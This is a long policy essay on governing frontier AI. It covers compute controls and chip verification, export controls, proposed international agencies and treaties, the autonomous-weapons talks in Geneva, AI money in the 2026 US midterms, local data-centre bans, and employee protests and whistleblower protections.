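Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give the standard argument for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Compute is detectable, because a frontier data centre is a huge building that can use as much electricity as a city. It is excludable, because a supplier can sell a chip to one buyer and withhold it from another. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make it, and there are near-monopolies in lithography and packaging.

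*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Controls could also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, because fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

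### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without permission. The number of calculations in a training run is

chips × calculations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 90 days on 32,000 H100s. A company with 5,000 would need 19 months. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁶ calculations without reading anybody's code, as long as they knew who held large numbers of chips and how long those chips were used for one job.

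They could start with a register of advanced chips. Each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and every seller would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would have to answer for it.

Developers would also announce large training runs in advance, and data-centre owners would report how their chips were used. To catch false reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

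Inspectors would visit the largest sites and could check a sample of the chips. If the owner had secretly sent 1 per cent of the chips elsewhere, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Companies will worry about their trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for that reason, so Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen racks, and only for tampering.

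Between visits, the chips could confirm where they were. A trusted server would send a chip a challenge and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is no further away than

200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. A server in Frankfurt could not get such a reply from a chip in Beijing, because the round trip takes at least 78 milliseconds. (The extra delay for a chip smuggled from Europe to China is thousands of times longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, which makes the test easier.) Because a smuggler cannot speed up a reply, a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its secret key. A slow reply may only mean a bad connection.

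Most of this system is still on paper.

| Step | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sellers' own records and export licences | A shared international register of advanced chips |
| Reporting | Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ calculations; a US reporting rule ended in January 2025 | Usage reports from data centres |
| Site inspection | US officials check some exported goods at the buyer's premises | International inspectors in data centres |
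| Location checks | Optional software that Nvidia built in 2025 | Compulsory checks on every exported chip |
| Remote control | Research designs | Chips that stop working without regular approval |

Even the complete system would have gaps. It would start without records of the chips already sold. A developer could split one training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. The limit would also become less effective over time as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take a sixteenth as many in less than three years.

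Remote control raises a different problem, because whoever can shut down smuggled chips could also shut down chips used by a hospital. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. Belfield mentions a design that would divide this power by requiring several parties to each approve a large training run with a cryptographic signature before the chips would start. If those parties were rival governments, none could approve a run alone, but any of them could block one.

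### What export controls have done

The United States has tried one part of hardware control since October 2022 by denying China the most advanced chips. The research group Epoch AI measured the result in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

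Two sites are weak evidence about two countries' total compute, and Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without any controls. But the gap between the sites is about fourteenfold, and restrictions on chipmaking machines have probably made it harder for Huawei to catch up. Despite the controls, Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, partly because distillation and better algorithms save compute. The controls seem to limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are.

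Smugglers also get around export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they would be enough for four of the 90-day training runs described above.

The US government's own interests may weaken its export controls more than smuggling does. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Others will find it hard to rely on a limit that the enforcer will waive for a share of the revenue. The controls also protect the lead of American developers and were never meant to restrain them.

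### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wants to use the same leverage to reward good behaviour. The first of the four institutions is domestic regulation of the largest training runs. Developers would notify their government before a run, and later they might also need an approved risk assessment, stronger protection against theft and permission to release the model. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough chips to compete.

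An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check whether countries followed them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also work to spread the technology's benefits. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Such a state could not rely on a stockpile for long, since each generation of chips soon becomes obsolete. To work, the agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members.

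The fourth institution is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly train frontier models. People often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the costs and got access according to what they paid. Belfield ranks the joint project against private and purely national ones on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility.

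Those rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the one on misuse is the most doubtful. After a pilot and a gradual increase in funding, the plan would merge the remaining projects into the joint one, so four frontier projects might become one. That would end the race among the allies' companies, as Leo wants, but it would also create a monopoly, which he wants to avoid. Several democracies would share control, so a plotter in one of them would have to get past the others. But there would be no rival developer with a comparable model to notice the plot, and a ministry that the project refused to supply would have no other supplier. Belfield also accepts that the chips would mostly belong to the United States' side of a divided world, since China would probably be in neither the project nor the agency.

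### The treaty and its inspectors

The Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. That treaty allows its members to export nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Historians disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty and how much to American security guarantees and threats, but the record does not show that such agreements are useless.

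The comparison is less encouraging on membership. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the nuclear treaty together, and both joined it. An AI agency without China would leave out the only country whose developers are close behind the American ones, and American officials would always have a reason to exempt their own companies from any rule that slowed them down.

The nuclear treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons while the others promise not to acquire any. Belfield expects a chip agreement to draw the same complaint of unequal treatment, with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the likely objectors. The complaint would be fair, because a hospital in Riyadh would depend for its chips on how the exporting states judged the Saudi government, and Saudis have no vote in those states.

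Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material at sites that governments declare, and for years they missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. A secret data centre might be easier to find than a secret laboratory because it would use so much electricity. Belfield projects that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But IAEA inspectors cannot punish violations. They report to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China, the two states an AI agreement would most need to restrain, each have a veto.

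The speed of setting up inspections also matters. The IAEA adopted its model agreement for full inspections about thirteen years after it was founded, and OpenAI went from its first language model to GPT-6 in less time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of successful verification. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart with a device that measured the neutrons coming through the casing. No comparable instrument can tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one. Counting chips avoids this problem by measuring the size of the training run instead, but size is only a rough guide to danger.

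### Koonin's case against

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks the comparison fails. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts rules on how people use AI within a country but argues that nobody can control its development worldwide.

One difficulty is verification. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and produce traces that satellites and air samples can detect. An order for dangerous DNA or a vaccination campaign may reveal even a biological weapons programme. Koonin argues that training an AI model leaves no such trace, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same as running a weather forecast.

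Self-interest is another obstacle to a treaty. Countries keep agreements when complying takes little sacrifice and break them when it takes more, as they have with promises to cut greenhouse gases. AI brings military advantages as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty is stronger. Authoritarian states would cheat in secret while democracies complied, so the treaty would restrain the wrong side.

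The third reason is that AI is useful. Giving up nuclear weapons was an abstract loss for most countries, but limiting AI would mean giving up better medicine and higher crop yields. Koonin therefore expects the opposition to come from oncologists, farmers and teachers rather than arms manufacturers.

Koonin's example only weakly supports the argument about verification. Switzerland's Apertus is that size, and its training took only about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ calculations that the limit would allow. A model of that size would be legal, so nobody would need to detect it. The training runs that an agreement would cover need tens of thousands of chips for months. As Belfield replies to the same objection, the finished model is intangible software, but the process of making it is not. Koonin's argument is stronger when applied to the future. If algorithms keep improving, dangerous training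 runs will shrink until they do resemble the computing used for weather forecasts, so hardware controls may work for only a few years.

Much of the complaint about lost benefits also doesn't apply to a limit on size, because an oncologist could go on using every existing model and smaller new ones. The limit would rule out any discoveries that the next, larger model could have made possible. Those may be substantial, but no patients or farmers are lobbying for them yet.

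Self-interest is the hardest of the three. Koonin assumes that a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and if that is true, no promise of restraint will last. But if both governments believe that a race could end with neither of them in control of the result, each prefers to hold back when it can be sure the other is too, and races only for fear of being left behind. Verification would then be very useful because it removes that fear. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose paper Koonin cites as a rival view, wants a rapid US-China détente built on AI arms control. So the disagreement is largely about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger, and those beliefs could change after one serious accident.

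Koonin would support narrow agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and on AI attacks against the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is the screening of DNA orders, where a few companies can check for dangerous sequences. The nuclear case has a small precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither side can inspect the other's compliance.

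Autonomous weapons fit this list badly. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may differ only in software from one that does not, and an army could switch between them overnight. A ban on autonomous weapons is therefore harder to verify, by Koonin's test, than a limit on data centres the size of power stations.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, and finally attack the data centre or its power supply. Each state would expect this, so none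 would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it.

The idea appeals because it needs no treaty, agency or trust. Its supporters can also cite precedents such as the Stuxnet virus, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Most experts attribute the virus to the United States and Israel.

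Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close it is. Jason Ross Arnold developed this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a state may miss a real breakthrough, or attack because it mistakes ordinary progress for one. Such a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

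Sabotage may also fail, because a developer whose data centre is bombed may have copies of the model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would push developers to hide their projects and defend them with soldiers, making the projects harder for citizens of the developers' own countries to oversee. Inspections would make the deterrent safer, since a state that could see its rival's training runs would be less likely to attack by mistake, but two governments able to agree on inspections would have less need of the deterrent.

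### The Geneva talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly asked governments to start negotiating binding rules, warning that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously. The rules they want would ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported both their call and the reply from countries including Russia and the United States that existing law was enough.

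On 30 October Leo joined the appeal. His encyclical had left unclear who should disarm AI, but this time he addressed governments, encouraging the states meeting in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also asked for international institutions through which people could challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

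A treaty on AI weapons seemed to have enough votes. The day before Leo spoke, 163 countries had backed a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A Peruvian ambassador had drafted a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027.

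But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the November conference. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of this account comes from closed meetings, but the final wording is not in dispute.

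An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result both a significant achievement and a glass "half full or half empty".

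The majority could write a separate treaty on autonomous weapons without the consensus rule. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs gave up on the same rule and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, much as Koonin would predict. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind mostly states that were not going to build the most advanced ones, though it might make those weapons costlier to sell and more embarrassing to use.

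The convention has had one success that resembles what Leo wants. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the major powers accepted the ban. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that armies could easily do without, and few generals would now say that about autonomous drones.

### Agreements on principles

One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. Members must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention directly to private companies or take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their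 national security, though these must still comply with international law. It would not have covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or Maven's targets in Iran.

Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

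The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the proposal at least reaches the right governments, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. The compact's effect will depend on how "independent checks" is interpreted. It could be the start of Belfield's agency if inspectors gain a right to enter data centres, but if each country assesses its own developers, the compact will commit signatories only to what they already planned to do.

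According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Waiting for those principles would delay measures that Britain could take alone. Britain cannot veto what Washington or Beijing does, but Parliament could give inspectors a right to enter Google DeepMind's London headquarters without asking any other country.

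## Voters, workers and campaign money

Parliament or Congress is more likely to give inspectors a right of entry if voters insist on it. People outside government and management cannot audit a model or block a chip export, but developers need their votes for friendly politicians, their land to build on and their skilled labour. Developers also need their own staff to keep quiet.

### Wide concern, few votes

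In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

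It is easy to tell a pollster that you are somewhat concerned about something that could happen, but few voters name AI when asked about their priorities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Was this the AI election?* (2026) that when a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, less than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

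Voters choose between candidates who also have positions on prices, abortion and war, so a politician can ignore a worry that most voters share if few of them base their vote on it. Even willing legislators have to agree on a remedy. In 2013, polls found that about 90 per cent of Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales, but a bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 have little consensus on AI, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), and President Trump would still have to sign any bill they passed.

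A small group of voters can decide a close race if they care enough about an issue to change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if 0.5 per cent of voters switch in the same direction, the margin moves by one percentage point. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favour AI safety rules, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters".

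### What the campaign money bought

Much of the money in the midterms came through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Carson's network, Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, as Sledge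 reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Such a group raises a large fund, spends heavily against a few opponents and relies on other politicians to notice. If the threat works, most legislators do what the group wants, and it never has to spend money against them.

Its main target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

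The table shows some of the races where they did spend money, using figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by AI campaign groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
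| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost in November |
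| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

(White puts the South Carolina spending lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

Party explains most of these results. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and Republicans lost whether their backers wanted more regulation or less. In the New York primary, where party was not a factor, $15 million was not enough to elect Bores. Both leading candidates favoured AI safety, so the result can't show what voters thought of the issue.

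Totals for the whole election are also a poor guide. By White's count, crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called and spent $74.7 million on the losers, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio. Win rates, in contrast, overstate the groups' success because they include easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

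The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes but expects Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass stronger laws. In almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the messages it posts for allied groups to copy. This shows that strategists thought the subject was useful, though they may have been wrong.

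Hashim's prediction about fear is the more plausible of the two, because Leading the Future's power depended on its reputation. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the group reported no new donations in the third quarter. It had just over $20 million left after the election. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

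The industry can easily afford to try again. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $79 million in about 14 hours. A developer can also support regulation and try to shape it, as Anthropic does. Bores's largest outside supporter was a network backed by one frontier developer, and his largest opponent received money from the president of another. Voters who want limits on the developers as a group need politicians who can win without support from either side.

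### Forty towns say no

Local governments have more direct power over data centres, which need land, building permits and usually a change in zoning. Data centres rarely need a federal permit, so a president who favours construction cannot simply overrule a county. In December Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, but Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, expects states and localities to keep most decisions about data centres.

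On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development and that more than half of the measures started as citizens' initiatives.

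The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio. Towns there such as Piqua and Urbana banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several of the seven votes in Illinois were advisory. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

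These places had chosen to hold a vote, often because residents were already angry, so they don't represent the whole country. But legislators elsewhere have also become less welcoming. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 32 per cent of the data-centre bills in an earlier review created or increased incentives for developers, compared with 11 per cent of the bills for 2026 sessions.

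Local bans have so far stopped very little construction. By November more than 300 local moratoriums were in force across 45 states, most commonly for one year. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked them against planned projects and expected them to delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, or 11 per cent. Most of the moratoriums covered the wrong site, did not affect the permit a project needed or came at the wrong time.

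A state can slow construction much more than a town can. SemiAnalysis left out a pause on permits in Texas, and Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze there the biggest single risk to American construction. They consider the 2027 data centres largely safe, because builders have already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states. But builders have not started on most of the 62 gigawatts they expect in 2028. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of planned American expansion. That forecast concerns what newly elected politicians could do, so it is consistent with the small effect of existing local bans.

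Developers' easiest way round a ban is to build somewhere else. Two-thirds of new data centres are heading for rural areas, but those areas had only a quarter of the nearly 700 local bans and restrictions that Tilton examined in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026). Rural residents often have no local newspaper to tell them about a project. A company could also build abroad. In 2025, OpenAI announced a large site in Abu Dhabi, where residents cannot vote out the government that would control the site.

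A veto could even strengthen the largest companies. If new data centres become harder to build, existing ones become more valuable, and a company that already owns plenty of compute gains an advantage over a newcomer that needs a site. The voters' complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. A developer could address all of them by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, without losing any power over its customers.

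A state could limit developers more by using its veto to bargain. It could grant permits only to owners who register their chips, report large training runs and admit inspectors, the same steps that a treaty on compute would need. Texas could impose these conditions without China's agreement, though a developer might then build in Oklahoma instead.

### Staff who refuse

In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its pledge on weapons. This remains the clearest case in which staff made a large AI company give up military work.

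The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, so the company had little to lose, and competitors were eager to hire its engineers. In 2024, staff occupied offices to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google shares with Amazon. Google dismissed about 50 of them and kept the contract, and the following year it dropped the weapons pledge.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic set off the protests of 2026. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to keep Anthropic's two limits, and some later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI added its clause on domestic surveillance in early March, after criticism of its agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement a few days later. Neither Google nor OpenAI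 withdrew, and by May both had agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

Employees have more power than this record suggests. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they got Altman reinstated within days. But many of them had shares to sell, and staff who own part of a company have a reason to protect its contracts. A walkout over a weapons contract would need similar numbers, and employees would have to risk their own money to protect people they don't know.

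Automation may weaken this lever before anyone organises such a walkout. Suppose AI does a share a of a developer's research without help, and the employees who leave did a share w of the rest. The company then loses

w × (1 − a)

of its research. If half the staff leave, it loses 50 per cent when AI does none of the work, 37.5 per cent when AI does a quarter and 5 per cent when AI does nine-tenths. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development. People still supervised that work, so a walkout would cost Anthropic more than the formula implies. For a while, the few people who can direct large numbers of AI agents may even be harder to replace than ordinary programmers were.

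But a company can more easily satisfy or carefully select a small staff. In the earlier example of 100 people who are each 95 per cent likely to comply, cutting the group to ten raises the chance that nobody refuses from 0.6 per cent to 60 per cent. Automation would also leave fewer people who know what the company is doing.

### Staff who talk

Employees who cannot stop a project can still tell others about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand within days and released former employees from it. Publicity worked quickly because the documents were clear and the problem was easy for OpenAI to fix.

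The law protects some whistleblowers. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk from its activities, or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. US federal law has no equivalent for AI, but it protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. Anthropic's staff would gain that protection when the company lists its shares, but it would not cover reports of a dangerous experiment that the company had described accurately to investors.

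OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 tested how far such protection extends. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

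The three researchers dispute this. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one as believing they were dismissed "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

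Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR, what their instructions allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff, and OpenAI has most of that evidence.

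Whatever the answer, the case shows a gap in SB 53. The law protects a safety researcher who takes a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee could therefore be fired for speaking to the people best able to tell whether the concern is justified. California could add independent evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.
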